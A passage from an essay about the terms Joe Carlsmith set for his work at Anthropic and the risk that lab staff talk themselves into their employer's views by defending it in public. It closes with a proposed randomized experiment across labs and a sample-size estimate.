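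Under Carlsmith's agreement with Anthropic, the company has to approve only what he writes about his work there. He can publish anything else, including on AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, though he tells the communications staff what he plans to write about AI. He doesn't think he has to defend the company, or to object whenever he disagrees with it. He also plans to stay in touch with people who hold different views, and to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave. If he concludes that joining was a mistake, he intends to say so and leave.

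His best protection may be that he has no duty to defend the company, so he never has to prepare a case he doubts. But he has argued publicly that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, and Kiesler's experiments suggest that this could make him harder to talk out of that view. His public criticisms, and his promise to leave if he turns out to be wrong, should have the opposite effect.

Carlsmith admits that several pressures remain. He thinks people easily absorb the views around them, and that he might end up in an echo chamber. He planned to accept shares, at least for now, and expected that social pressure, confidential information and a lack of time might limit what he writes. He also refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because he saw no strong reason to distrust his own future conclusions. That is sensible, since he may learn something,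 but it also means that a change in his views wouldn't show whether he had learned or persuaded himself.

Carlsmith settled these terms before he started, whereas a junior engineer who has already signed a contract has much less to bargain with.

### An experiment that labs could run

Researchers could test directly for self-persuasion at several labs by recruiting staff who are willing to defend a recent release in public and randomly assigning them to three groups. One group would give about six interviews over three months. Another would spend the same amount of time giving public talks on an unrelated technical subject. The third would only listen to the first group's interviews, which would help separate the effect of speaking from that of hearing the arguments.

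No speaker would have to say anything she didn't believe, and anyone could stop at any time. The researchers would still count people who stopped as members of their original group. Otherwise, doubters dropping out of the interviews would make the speakers look more convinced as a group.

Everyone would make private forecasts before the lottery, after the three months, and six months later. The questions would have to be about events that people can check, such as whether the lab will report a serious misuse of the model within a year. Participants would also say how sure they were and whether they thought the release was right. At the end, they would all read the same new test results, so that researchers could see whether the speakers had become slower to change their minds. A university would store the answers under codes that the labs couldn't link to names.

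For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, each group would need about

15.7 × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

people, where *r* is the correlation between their first and later forecasts. If *r* is 0.8, an effect of 0.26, as in the 39-laboratory experiment, would require about 84 people per group, or roughly 250 in total. An effect of 0.13, half the gap between the two sides at the debating tournaments, would require about 334 per group, or 1,000 in total. Several labs together could probably find 250 volunteers, since 533 Anthropic employees signed the July statement on its first day. Finding 1,000 would be much harder.

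A second lottery could assign half of the speakers to list the weaknesses of the release before each interview, though testing this reliably would take more people. The labs would have to give every group the same access to internal test results and, for three months, give up choosing their best speakers. They would also have to agree in advance to let the university publish the results, even if they were embarrassing.
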